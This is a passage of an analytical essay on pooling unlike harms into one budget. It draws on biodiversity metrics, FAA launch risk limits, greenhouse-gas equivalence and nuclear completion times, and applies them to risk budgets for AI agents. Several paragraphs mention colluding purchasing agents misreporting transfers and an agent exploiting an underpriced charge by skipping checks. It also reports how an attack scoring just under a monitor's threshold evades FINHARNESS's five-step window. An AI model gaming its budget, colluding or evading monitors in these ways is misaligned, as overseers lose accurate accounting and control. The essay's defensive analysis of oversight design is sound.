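Defra keeps separate accounts for habitats measured by area, for hedgerows and for watercourses. Developers may not add, trade or convert units between these accounts, and each one must grow by 10%. Suppose the site also had 100 metres of hedge of medium distinctiveness in moderate condition, worth 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8 hedgerow units. The third plan has 0.86 area units to spare, but the developer can't use them to make up for removing the hedge. Software has to be written carefully to keep the accounts apart, and the version history in *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides* lists a correction to an error in the trading rules between hedgerows and area habitats.

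Within an account, *trading rules* restrict which habitats can replace each other. For area habitats, they work like this:

- Developers can replace a habitat of low distinctiveness with any habitat in the same band or a higher one.
- They must replace a medium one with another medium habitat of the same broad type, such as grassland, or with anything from a higher band.
- They must replace a high one with the same type of habitat.

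These rules matter a great deal when the exchange rate is doubtful. One hectare of lowland calcareous grassland, a chalk or limestone habitat of high distinctiveness, has 6 × 2 = 12 units when it is in moderate condition. By units alone, 1.4 hectares of neutral grassland in good condition would replace it. If Defra had numbered the distinctiveness bands 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their order would be the same, but replacing the hectare would take 1.9 hectares.

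Under the trading rules, the developer has to create calcareous grassland. In good condition, this yields 6 × 3 × 0.33 × 0.490 = 2.91 units per hectare, so the replacement must cover 4.1 hectares. The distinctiveness score of 6 appears on both sides of this calculation and cancels out, so the area would be the same whatever score Defra gave this habitat. Requiring like for like removes the weakest exchange rate from the decision and leaves only those for condition, difficulty and delay. The trading rules apply only until the developer has replaced the loss, and the extra 10% can come from any habitat in the same account.

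#### Losses outside the formula

Defra's software leaves damage to irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland and veteran trees, out of its unit calculation. The developer must instead agree compensation with the planning authority case by case. A developer who improves such a habitat without damaging it can still earn units for the improvement. For other habitats of very high distinctiveness, developers should give priority to replacing losses with the same type of habitat, but they can also negotiate special compensation.

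Under this rule, an authority can still accept such a loss with suitable compensation, although planning policy tells developers to avoid it. The rule prevents a surplus of neutral grassland from offsetting the loss of an ancient wood. But it also means that destroying the wood deducts no units from the accounts, so the wood's protection depends entirely on people doing their jobs outside the formula.

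Defra also defines reversibility by a deadline. A damaged habitat doesn't count as lost if the developer can restore it to its former type and condition within two years. In the June 2026 edition, Defra extended the deadline to five years for habitats of low or very low distinctiveness on major infrastructure projects. The planning authority may approve exceptions for cases the formula handles badly, such as large river restorations, but only with evidence about the particular site. A developer who still can't find enough units can buy credits from the government as a last resort, which puts a money price on the shortfall.

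### What the units measure

If units are a good proxy, places with more units should have more wildlife. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared units per hectare with wildlife records from 24 sites across England. The researchers looked at the number of species, their abundance, how many were threatened, how widespread they were and whether they had declined. One of the researchers, Jo Treweek, had helped to develop the framework behind the official formula.

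The units correlated with most of the measures for plants, but with none for birds or butterflies. Habitats with more units had plants with smaller ranges and steeper past declines, which a score for distinctiveness should reflect. But each extra unit per hectare was associated with only 1% more plant species. If that rate held over the full range, from 2 to 24 units per hectare, the top habitats would have twelve times as many units as the bottom ones but only about a quarter more plant species.

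The evidence is weakest for birds, because only eight sites had bird records and the researchers had to estimate units for each bird route by averaging nearby plots. Still, Marshall and colleagues expect a 10% gain in units to bring small benefits for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies. Marshall also told the University of Cambridge that farming methods greatly affect the ecological value of cropland, an effect that the low score for cropland does not reflect. Defra makes an exception for field margins in its tables, but a cereal field scores the same however the farmer manages it.

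The inputs are uncertain too. In *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring biodiversity metrics for nature markets measure true change*, Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues tested 155 ecologists who do such surveys or might do them. In an online test, the ecologists judged the condition of four habitats from photographs and videos. They recognised poor condition more reliably than good condition in three of the four. For neutral grassland in good condition, the chance of a correct answer was only 53%, even when the researchers also accepted "moderate". Neither training nor years of experience made a significant difference. Ecologists may well do better in the field, where they can look more closely.

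Salamanca Leon and colleagues then simulated ecologists surveying 10,000 patches twice, with the error rates from the test. For two kinds of grassland that stayed in good condition throughout, the average recorded gain was above 10%. This bias comes from averaging percentages. If surveyors record a good patch as moderate and later as good, it shows a gain of 50%, but the reverse order shows a loss of only 33%. The total number of units across all patches doesn't rise on average when both surveys have the same error rates.

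For a single developer, however, one error can decide whether a plan passes. If the surveyor of the two-hectare pasture had recorded its condition as poor, the site would have started with 4 units and needed only 4.4. The plan for moderate neutral grassland, which failed with a loss of 16%, would then have passed with a gain of 67%.

### Drift towards whatever is cheap

These errors are unintentional, but people who know the rates can also see which deviations use little of the budget. zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory Biodiversity Net Gain*, studied building plans in six council areas that had adopted similar rules early. Together, the plans would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34%, mostly in exchange for promises of smaller but better habitats years later. The rules allow this because the formula lets a developer offset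 a definite loss of land with a forecast gain in quality, just as one hectare of good grassland replaced two hectares of pasture in the example.

Some of Defra's rules address more deliberate methods. A developer could fell a wood before the survey to lower the starting score, so if there is no evidence of what stood there, Defra requires compensation as if it had been woodland of high distinctiveness. Defra also tells developers not to shrink the baseline for the 10% by redrawing the site boundary to leave out land they only plan to improve.

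The colluding purchasing agents exploited a charge that was too low when they passed off final transfers as refundable. An AI agent that minimises its charges would also exploit such a charge, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose each check in the migration costs $150 of extra computing, and skipping one causes an expected loss of $240, but the operator charges only $120 for skipping it. The agent saves $30 of its budget every time it skips a check, while the company ends up $90 worse off. If the operator had overcharged for some other deviation by the same amount, the two errors wouldn't cancel out, because the agent would avoid the overpriced deviation and repeat the underpriced one. Rates that are right on average can therefore still produce a bad total when an agent chooses deviations by their charges.

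### Rates that can be defended

The rates that survive these objections apply to a specific change within a specific range, such as one skipped check when the backup exists. They are based on outcomes that someone can later observe, so the company can revise its 3% estimate for the chance of a faulty export when its records show 6%. They also have a margin of error, and the software doesn't rely on them when the verdict could change within that margin. The charges for overspending and for routine checks can meet this standard. A charge for deleting old backups can too, if the company has deleted many before. A charge for a changed goal usually can't, because the consequences of the change depend on everything the agent does afterwards.

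Deviations that serve the same purpose are easier to exchange. Two checks on the same export both reduce the chance of faulty records, so the operator can compare them by how many faults each one catches, without deciding how much computing time a customer record is worth.

Where a rate is doubtful but useful, the operator can limit the damage from an error by capping how often anyone may use the rate. With a budget of $800 and a charge of $120 per skipped check, an agent can skip six checks. If each skipped check actually loses the company $240 on average, the ledger shows $720 for an average total loss of $1,440. A cap of two skipped checks would reduce this understatement from $720 to at most $240.

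## What pooling gains and what it hides

A cap on skipped checks limits the damage from a wrong exchange rate, but any allowance left under the cap can't be used for other deviations. Pooling the limits removes that waste. Two fields have moved in opposite directions on pooling. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, merged three limits on harm to the public into one. In climate policy, where countries already add different greenhouse gases together, more than thirty researchers asked in 2022 for separate figures for long-lived and short-lived gases.

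### Three limits on launch casualties become one

A rocket that fails can injure people on the ground with debris, toxic propellant or a blast wave that shatters distant windows. Analysts estimate the *expected casualties* from each hazard the way they estimate expected loss, but count injured people instead of dollars. Until 2016 the FAA allowed an expendable rocket 30 expected casualties per million launches from debris, 30 from toxic release and 30 from blast.

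According to the FAA's proposal for the change, published in the Federal Register (2014), the agency first planned a stricter rule in 2000, with a single limit of 30 on all three hazards together. Commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA considered a higher joint limit but had no launch record to base one on, so in 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30.

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million, on the sum of the three risks. Analysts round the sum to one significant figure before comparing it with the limit. The table applies both rules to four launches, in expected casualties per million launches.

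| Launch | Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk spread evenly | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | passes | passes |
| Debris only | 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 | fails | passes |
| Mostly debris and blast | 90 | 9 | 50 | 149 | fails | passes |
| The same with slightly more debris | 92 | 9 | 50 | 151 | fails | fails |

The first two rows show the FAA's main argument. Under the old rule, a launch with 90 expected casualties per million could go ahead, while one with 31 could not because all of its risk came from debris. The unused allowance for toxic gas does not make a serious injury from debris any less harmful.

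The third launch passes only because the FAA also raised the limit to 100 and then rounded. It would have failed if the FAA had pooled the hazards under a limit of 90, the most that the old rule allowed in total. Every launch that met the old limits also meets the new one, so the reform both pooled the hazards and loosened the total. The comparison between 90 and 31 supports the pooling but not the higher limit.

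One reason for the looser limit was that the FAA had needed to grant a waiver for every commercial mission to the International Space Station. For SpaceX's launch in 2012, analysts put the risk from debris at between 98 and 121 per million, from toxic release at less than 10, and from blast at almost nothing. The highest estimates add up to less than 131, which rounds to 100 and would pass today. A pooled limit of 90 would still have required a waiver. The FAA estimated that fewer waivers would save the industry and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

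### Why these hazards can share a unit

The FAA once doubted that anyone could add together the risks from falling metal, toxic gas and glass broken by a blast. These hazards injure people in different ways, and analysts had made different cautious assumptions about each. For example, they might assume that everyone is indoors near a window when estimating blast injuries, but that some of the same people are outside when estimating injuries from toxic gas.

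By 2014 the agency had an answer to each problem. Doctors already use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which ranks injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable), and the FAA counts anyone with an injury of level 3 or above as a casualty, whatever the cause. The exchange rate between hazards is therefore one to one, and nobody has to set it by judgement. Analysts can avoid counting the same person in two places by using realistic assumptions about where people are, and they must correct any double counting they know of before they round the total.

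The unit still hides differences in severity. A broken leg at level 3 counts as much as a death, so if debris mostly killed people and toxic gas mostly injured them, two launches with the same total could differ greatly in expected deaths. Separate limits of 30 had the same problem because they used the same definition of a casualty.

None of the nine commenters on the proposal objected to adding the hazards. Seven were companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence of what people living under the flight paths thought. Blue Origin wanted a limit ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, because the government had sometimes accepted that much risk for its own missions. The FAA refused, arguing that a normal limit should be stricter than what a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances, and that there had been too few flights above 1 in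 10,000 to justify a higher limit.

The evidence for the new number was also limited. The US Air Force had adopted a joint limit of 100 per million in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old standard, and NASA had done the same after about 129. But even if each of those 5,000 launches had carried a risk of 100 per million, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.5, and the chance of no casualties at least 50%. A record without casualties therefore can't show whether 30 or 100 is the right limit. In 2016 the FAA relied on the judgement of the Air Force and NASA, and on a law that limits its regulation to what safety requires. It said that it wasn't relying on a small number of successful launches.

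### Rounding up to 149

The rounding was the most disputed part of the reform. ACTA, a company that develops tools for analysing launch risk, supported adding the hazards together but pointed out that a limit of 100 rounded to one significant figure allows values up to just under 150. That is 50% above what the Air Force and NASA allowed, a difference ACTA called "real and significant".

The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough to tell 100 from 149. Doubling the probability of failure doubles the expected casualties, and that probability is hard to estimate. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failure on one later mission. The probability is even harder to estimate for new rockets. After two successful flights, a standard method gives a 28% chance of failure on the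 next one, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

These examples are good evidence that the second digit means little, but they don't justify giving the launch company the benefit of the doubt. If an estimate of 149 could easily be half the true figure, a cautious regulator would accept less than 100, much as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software counts a bad outcome against the budget instead of an average one. Rounding also only moves the sharp boundary from 100 to 150, where a difference of 2 per million still decides whether a rocket can fly.

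ACTA suggested a limit of 90 per million, which rounding would turn into 95. The FAA thought that this, too, implied more precision than the estimates have. ACTA also suggested requiring more analysis and more safety measures as the risk rises above 30, and again above 100. The FAA saw potential value in this but considered it too large a change for that rule. The suggestion is similar to referring doubtful runs to a person instead of passing or failing them.

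### The limits that stayed separate

A total over the whole population doesn't show who bears the risk. If a total risk of 1 in 10,000 is spread evenly over a million people, each has a 1 in 10 billion chance of becoming a casualty. If the launch threatens only a farmhouse with four people in it, each has a 1 in 40,000 chance. The FAA therefore kept a separate limit of one in a million for any individual, which the farmhouse example would exceed 25 times over. The agency had never waived this limit, and had turned down the only company that asked, because operators can almost always find a reasonable way to protect one person.

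The FAA also split one limit in two. Before 2016, if a spacecraft went into orbit and came back, the combined debris risk from its launch and reentry could not exceed 30 per million. A launch that used all 30 left nothing for reentry. Now each phase has its own limit of 1 in 10,000. The FAA's main reason was that the operator checks the spacecraft in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down. By then the launch is over, and reentry mostly endangers different people.

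ACTA pointed out that a spacecraft that fails its check will eventually fall anyway, even if the operator can't bring it down deliberately. The FAA agreed that its limits ignored this risk and explained that the law let it license only deliberate reentries. For suborbital flights, which go up and come straight down, the FAA kept a single limit for the whole trip, because nobody can decide halfway that the vehicle shouldn't return.

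#### The Starship waiver

SpaceX's Starship tests fell between these two cases. The rocket flew almost fast enough to reach orbit and came down in the Indian Ocean, so the FAA treated each test as suborbital and applied a single limit of 1 in 10,000. In April 2024 SpaceX asked for two limits, one for launch and one for reentry. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) allows a total of 2 in 10,000, provided that neither phase exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX can't move allowance between the phases, so a flight with 0.2 in 10,000 at launch and 1.6 in 10,000 at reentry would break the reentry limit, although its total of 1.8 in 10,000 is within the combined limit.

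The FAA justified the waiver by comparing the near-orbital test with a full orbital mission. If Starship broke down in orbit, it could fall almost anywhere along its path, and the agency calculated that such a fall would carry 40 to 50 times the allowed risk. Stopping just short of orbit makes it nearly certain that any dangerous debris lands in the ocean. Yet a full orbital mission would have had two allowances, while the safer near-orbital test had only one.

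This is a sensible correction, but it doesn't follow from the reasons the FAA gave in 2016. Starship's return on these flights is as inevitable as any suborbital rocket's, with no decision in between. The two allowances were meant to avoid penalising the safer route, and the penalty existed because the limits for orbital missions left out the risk of a random fall.

### The current rule and the proposals to change it

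The limit of 1 in 10,000 still stood in August 2026, according to *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The code now also pools the three hazards in the individual limit. This made the limit stricter, because an expendable rocket could previously expose one person to a one-in-a-million risk from each hazard. Whether pooling loosens or tightens a rule depends on where the regulator sets the joint limit.

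People on ships now count towards the public total, although the 2016 limit left them out. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), by a group of industry and government advisers, criticizes the FAA for adding this risk without raising the limit or explaining why not. Some launches that were legal before may now exceed the limit or need extra precautions. The database migration would have the same problem if the operator began counting slow responses to customers against the budget but left the limit at 20 points.

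Other harms remain outside the total. The FAA sets separate limits on the chance that an aircraft is hit and on the chance that an important asset, such as a national security facility, stops working. It doesn't convert a disabled facility into a number of casualties.

An expected total is also the same for a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person and a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring a thousand. For accidents that could hurt many people, a further rule requires the operator to be able to abort the flight, to demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, or to keep the expected casualties from any foreseeable failure, assuming it happens, to 1 in 1,000.

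Recent proposals concern what goes into these calculations more than the limit itself. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes changes from November 2026 to the rules on large accidents. One of them is another case of pooling. Some companies calculate one figure for flights that the operator aborts and another for flights that stray off course. The FAA would require a single average for each type of failure, which could pass even if one of the two figures alone were too high. Novelly's *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (2026) reported that in December the Transportation Department planned to leave launch companies' own staff out of a required assessment of harm from debris, which could lower the calculated risk without making any launch safer.

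The advisory committee does want the FAA to consider higher limits, and a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

#### No total across launches

The FAA pools hazards within a launch, but it has no comparable limit for all launches together. Novelly reports 217 commercial launches in the United States in 2025, for which the per-launch limit would allow a total of about 0.02 expected casualties. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). If each used its full allowance, the total would be one expected casualty a year. As with the fifty purchasing agents, each launch could pass its own check while the total grew about fiftyfold.

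Until recently, the FAA kept a running total for aircraft. It let no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months fly through the outer parts of the areas where debris might fall. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, explains that this cap gave the agency 95% confidence that there would be no fatal accident in 80 years. The FAA dropped the cap in June 2026, at a time when it expected launches to multiply. It also suggested to the advisory committee an annual risk budget for the whole launch industry, but the members couldn't agree unanimously on any approach.

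### How methane becomes carbon dioxide

Countries report their greenhouse gases under the Paris Agreement as one total, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The exchange rate is the 100-year *global warming potential*:

warming potential = (heat trapped over 100 years by 1 tonne of the gas) / (heat trapped over 100 years by 1 tonne of carbon dioxide)

The Paris reporting rules convert methane to carbon dioxide equivalent at a rate of 28, a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. A country that emits one tonne of methane therefore reports 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Physics determines the rate once someone has chosen the period over which to compare the gases' effects. The rate of 28 is for 100 years, and the rate for 20 years is about 80.

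The choice matters so much because the gases disappear from the air at very different speeds. Methane lasts about 12 years on average, so less than 2% of today's methane emissions will remain after 50 years. About 40% of today's carbon dioxide emissions will still be in the air after a century, and some will remain after thousands of years. If emissions of both gases hold steady, methane soon levels off because roughly as much breaks down each year as people add, while carbon dioxide keeps building up.

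Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, give a formula that accounts for this. It estimates how much carbon dioxide would have about the same effect on temperature as a changing flow of methane:

warming-equivalent emissions = 4.53 × E(this year) − 4.25 × E(20 years ago)

where E is the methane converted at the usual rate of 28. Suppose one country starts to emit 1 million tonnes of methane a year and another starts to emit 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both continue for a century and then stop. Their reported totals are identical throughout.

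| Years since the start | Reported total for each country | Carbon dioxide with the same warming as the methane |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 560 | 2,540 |
| 50 | 1,400 | 2,770 |
| 100 | 2,800 | 3,160 |
| 120, after both stop in year 100 | 2,800 | 780 |

The figures are in millions of tonnes. After 50 years, the methane has caused about twice as much warming as the carbon dioxide, and after a century about 13% more. Twenty years after both countries stop emitting, three-quarters of the warming from methane has gone, while nearly all of the warming from carbon dioxide remains. No single exchange rate could make the two columns agree in every row. A rate of 80 would be more accurate in the early decades and less accurate later.

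### Two baskets or one

Smith, Lowe and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of greenhouse-gas emissions for peak temperature limits*, found that peak warming depends on the total amount of long-lived gases emitted over time and the yearly rate at which short-lived ones are emitted. They suggested capping the cumulative total for a basket of long-lived gases, such as carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, and the emission rate for a basket of short-lived ones, such as methane. Countries could still trade one gas for another within a basket.

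In *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets*, Allen and colleagues (2022) propose letting governments and companies keep a single target in carbon dioxide equivalent, provided they state how much of it comes from each group of gases. Anyone could then work out the target's effect on temperature. The signatories include scientists who had disagreed publicly about how to count methane, which suggests that separate figures are easier to agree on than a better conversion rate between gases.

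The main argument for a single basket is that it lowers costs. Reilly and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-gas assessment of the Kyoto Protocol*, modelled the 1997 treaty that first let countries trade gases at these rates. They found that its targets were much cheaper to meet by counting cuts in every gas than by cutting carbon dioxide alone, because countries could start with the cheapest cuts. Under stricter limits, though, the supposedly equivalent strategies led to considerably different amounts of warming.

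A wrong exchange rate may not waste much money either. Johansson, Persson and Azar (2006), in *The cost of using global warming potentials*, compared the official rates with those that would meet a temperature target most cheaply. The two sets differed significantly, but using the official rates added only 3.8% to the cost of cutting emissions in their main case. A common rate is also simple and gives companies one price to plan around. These are good reasons to permit trading, but they aren't reasons to avoid separate reporting, because it still allows every trade.

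The 3.8% figure also depends on the assumption that policymakers fix the temperature target and adjust total emissions until they meet it. When a country fixes total emissions instead, the resulting temperature depends on its mix of gases. If it offsets permanent emissions of carbon dioxide by cutting methane once, the world will be cooler for some decades and warmer afterwards.

#### Who wants the split

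Livestock farmers have a clear interest in separate treatment. Under the usual rate, a herd that emits a million tonnes of methane a year counts as 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the 2021 formula, a herd that has been the same size for more than 20 years counts as about 8 million, while a new herd of that size counts as 127 million for its first 20 years. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, object that this favours countries with high past emissions. The same methane counts 16 times as much for a poor country that wants to start farming as for a rich country with large old herds. The formula describes the change in temperature correctly, but fairness doesn't require using existing emissions as the baseline, as the formula does.

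Methane from farming makes up a large share of New Zealand's emissions. In 2019 the country set separate legal targets for 2050, requiring net zero emissions of long-lived gases but a cut of only 24% to 47% in methane from farming and waste. Farm groups argued that methane should only have to stop adding to warming. In October 2025 the government announced a lower range of 14% to 24%, although its climate commission had recommended a stricter target. Because the targets were separate, the government could do this without changing the one for carbon dioxide.

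A separate limit can also be used to demand deeper cuts. More than a hundred countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which began in 2021 and aims to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. Supporters want fast cuts because these would slow warming within a couple of decades. People with opposite aims can support separating the gases, because doing so doesn't settle how strict each limit should be. The Paris rules keep the 100-year rate for national totals but allow countries to add figures based on other measures.

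### Lasting and passing effects

The FAA could pool its hazards because a casualty from debris and a casualty from toxic gas are the same harm. Methane and carbon dioxide also cause the same harm, but methane fades while carbon dioxide accumulates, so a conversion rate that fits one period is wrong for another. Before pooling two deviations, an operator has to check both what they damage and how their effects change over time.

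Suppose the migration agent slows the company's website for one afternoon, which costs $300 in lost sales, and also leaves a software fault that costs $10 a day. If the operator counts losses over 30 days, it charges $300 for each deviation. But if nobody fixes the fault for a year, it costs $3,650. An agent that avoids ten slow afternoons by leaving ten more such faults would be charged the same total but cost the company $33,500 more over the year. The operator could pool slowdowns with other brief disruptions and limit how many the agent causes in a week. It should separately limit how many faults remain unrepaired, and that count shouldn't reset each week.

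## Do charges add up across steps?

A pooled budget also relies on each deviation doing the same damage whatever else has gone wrong. In the database migration, the skipped check and the deleted backup have expected losses of $120 and $400 separately but $1,000 together, because a faulty export costs far more to repair once the backup is gone. At $40 a point, the pair should use 25 points instead of 13. The run's total then rises from 19 to 31, over the limit of 20.

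Sums of charges aren't always too low. Whether they are depends on what the charges measure.

### Adding probabilities

A sum is safest when each charge is the probability of a different failure. Whatever the failures are,

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This inequality is the *union bound*. If each of the migration's 12 steps has a 1% chance of corrupting customer records, the bound is 12%. The true chance is 12% if no two steps can fail in the same run, 11.4% if they fail independently, and 1% if one hidden fault makes them all fail at once. The sum can't be too low, because it counts every bad run at least once, but it can be much too high, because it counts a run again for each additional failure. With 100 such steps, the bound is 100%, while independent failures would corrupt records in only 63% of runs.

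Engineers use the bound in *chance-constrained planning*, where they look for the best plan whose total chance of failure stays within a limit. Calculating that total exactly is often hard, because each step affects the conditions for the next. The bound lets planners give each step its own share of the limit instead, which they call *risk allocation*. If every step stays within its share and the shares sum to 1%, the whole plan has at most a 1% chance of failing.

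Dividing the allowed risk equally among steps is usually wasteful. *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability of Failure* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a racing car, which can gain time at a corner by taking a more difficult path. The paper's algorithm finds the best plan for a given division of risk, moves risk from steps that don't need their full share to steps where the risk limit constrains the plan, and then plans again. Ono and Williams tested it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle.

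In the migration, suppose the limit is 1%, the export has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the copying has a 0.9% chance unless the operator pays $300 for extra safeguards. If the limit is split evenly, the copying exceeds its 0.5% share, so the operator has to pay. Allocating 0.1% to the export and 0.9% to the copying makes the $300 unnecessary while keeping the total at 1%.

This is a scalar budget with a proof, but the proof holds only if each probability is correct for the plan as the agent carries it out. If the agent skips the check on the export, corrupted records are more likely to reach the copying step, so the 0.9% no longer applies.

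### Percentiles and expected shortfall

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each purchase at the 95th percentile of its loss, which the loss exceeds in only 5% of cases. Percentiles have no equivalent of the union bound, so the 95th percentile of the total loss can be higher than the sum of these charges.

Charges set at the 95th percentile of loss can add up to less than the 95th percentile of the total loss. If two independent items each have a 4% chance of losing $100, each loses nothing in 96% of cases, so its 95th percentile is $0 and the budget charges nothing for it. The chance that neither loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. That is less than 95%, so the 95th percentile for the two together is $100. Fifty such items would also be charged nothing, although the 95th percentile of their total loss is $400.

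The usual fix is to use *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If an item has a 4% chance of losing $100 and no other possible loss, its expected shortfall is $80, because the $100 loss occurs in four-fifths of those worst cases.

| Charge | One item | Two charges added | Two items measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Expected shortfall | $80 | $160 | $103 |

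The sum of expected shortfalls is never below the expected shortfall of the total, however the losses depend on one another. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) required this property of any sensible measure of financial risk, and percentiles lack it. The purchasing budget is less exposed than the example suggests because every order carries a substantial charge. Losses that rise together can still exceed the charges, however. Pan and colleagues already use a kind of expected shortfall when they average the worst simulated outcomes of an action.

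Expected shortfall accounts for losses that occur together, as long as the total is the sum of the separate losses. It still fails when the agent both skips the check and deletes the backup, because $480 of the expected loss comes from the combination, and no measure of either deviation alone would include it.

### The largest score or the sum

An operator could also count only the largest charge. If the charges are probabilities of different failures, the chance that at least one failure happens lies between the largest probability and the sum, so for the 12 steps it is between 1% and 12%. The largest probability is the better estimate when the failures share one cause, and the sum is better when they rarely happen together.

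*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both rules in software that supervises AI agents in finance. Within a step, the software takes the highest of several danger scores. A request that pressures the agent and a tool call with a dangerous setting each score 0.85, and a step with both also scores 0.85. This is reasonable because both may be evidence of the same attack.

The software adds the scores from the last five steps and has a stronger language model review the case if the total exceeds 1. In one attack, every step scored 0.22, so a rule that used only the largest score would not have flagged it. The sum reached 1.10 at the fifth step, and the agent then referred the case to a person.

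The five-step window misses an attacker who scores 0.20 at every step, because the sum within the window never exceeds 1. A running total over all steps would catch this attacker at the sixth step, but it would also flag a legitimate job that only reads data, at 0.10 a step, by the eleventh.

On 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests, the software cut the attackers' success rate from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. These figures are weak evidence for summing, because Jia and colleagues didn't compare the sum with the maximum, and the sum triggered the stronger reviewer on about 20% of steps in both attacks and legitimate requests. When that reviewer checked every step, the attackers' success rate fell to 8.4%. The sum mainly saved money by reducing calls to the stronger reviewer from 646 to 138.

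### Repair deadlines at nuclear reactors

US nuclear plants have a more rigorous way to combine unlike deviations. A plant's licence lists equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If a listed pump or generator is out of service, the operator normally has a fixed time, such as seven days, to repair it or start shutting down. Under a voluntary scheme, the operator can instead calculate a longer deadline, called a *risk-informed completion time*, based on how much the outage raises the chance of *core damage* (significant melting of the nuclear fuel).

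The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gives the formula in the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2024). In plain terms it is

charge = (yearly chance of core damage now − yearly chance with everything working) × hours / 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Pumps, valves and generators all draw on the same budget, and the plant's own risk model supplies the exchange rates.

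The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* sets these limits:

- If the charge will exceed 1 in a million, the operator must take precautions, such as postponing other risky work.
- The operator must finish the repair before the charge reaches 10 in a million, and within 30 days in any case.
- The operator may not voluntarily enter a state in which the yearly chance of core damage is above 1 in 1,000.

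A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material early.

#### Two outages at once

Suppose a plant loses outside power once a century. To prevent core damage, it then needs either of its two diesel generators or its steam-driven pump to work. Each of the three fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. With all three in service, the yearly chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.25 in a million. The figures are invented and leave out every other kind of accident.

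| Out of service | Yearly chance, per million | Increase | Precautions needed after | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diesel | 25 | 23.75 | 15 days | 30 days |
| Steam pump | 25 | 23.75 | 15 days | 30 days |
| Both, if the increases are added | 48.75 | 47.5 | 7.7 days | 30 days |
| Both, from the full model | 500 | 498.75 | 18 hours | 7.3 days |

Each missing machine multiplies the chance of core damage by 20, so two multiply it by 400. Adding the separate increases understates the risk by a factor of ten, so the operator would keep the 30-day deadline when the right one is about a week.

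The union bound doesn't help here, because it applies to different failures in one plant. The two separate increases describe the same accident in two plants, one without a diesel and one without the pump. Neither includes the case where both machines are missing and the last diesel fails.

Charges do add up over time, because core damage this week and core damage next week are different events. Repairing the diesel one week and the pump the next uses about 0.9 of the budget of 10 in a million, while having both machines out in the same week uses 9.6. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, advises plants to change the schedule when a combination of jobs leads to high risk.

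#### Rerunning the model

A plant calculates these charges with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. When a piece of equipment goes out of service, the software marks it as failed and recalculates the whole tree. A lookup table wouldn't work, because even 30 pieces of equipment have more than a billion combinations of working and not working.

For a planned change, the operator must do this beforehand. After an unexpected failure, the operator has 12 hours, or less if the standard deadline is shorter. Suppose the diesel has been out for 20 days when the steam pump breaks. The outage has used 1.3 in a million. The remaining 8.7 will last 6.4 days at the new rate, so the deadline moves from day 30 to day 26.

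An operator who added the separate figures for a week with both machines out would record a charge about 8.7 in a million too low. The NRC calls such a shortfall a risk deficit and uses it to grade the seriousness of the mistake. Precautions can lower the grade, but the benefits of some are generally impossible to measure, so even this scheme relies on some numbers set by convention. The NRC counts one or two types of precaution as cutting the risk by half an order of magnitude (about a factor of three), and three or more types as cutting it by a factor of ten.

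Some plants look at the current level of risk instead of a running total. In Weglian's example, the most serious alert starts at 20 times the normal risk. A plant with one diesel missing would reach that level at once, although under the running total the operator would have 15 days before having to take any precautions. Using multiples of normal risk also penalises improvements. If better diesels failed only 2% of the time, the yearly risk with one missing would fall from 25 to 10 in a million, but the multiple would rise from 20 to 50. According to Weglian, most US plant operators are moving to running totals.

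### A veto beside the budget

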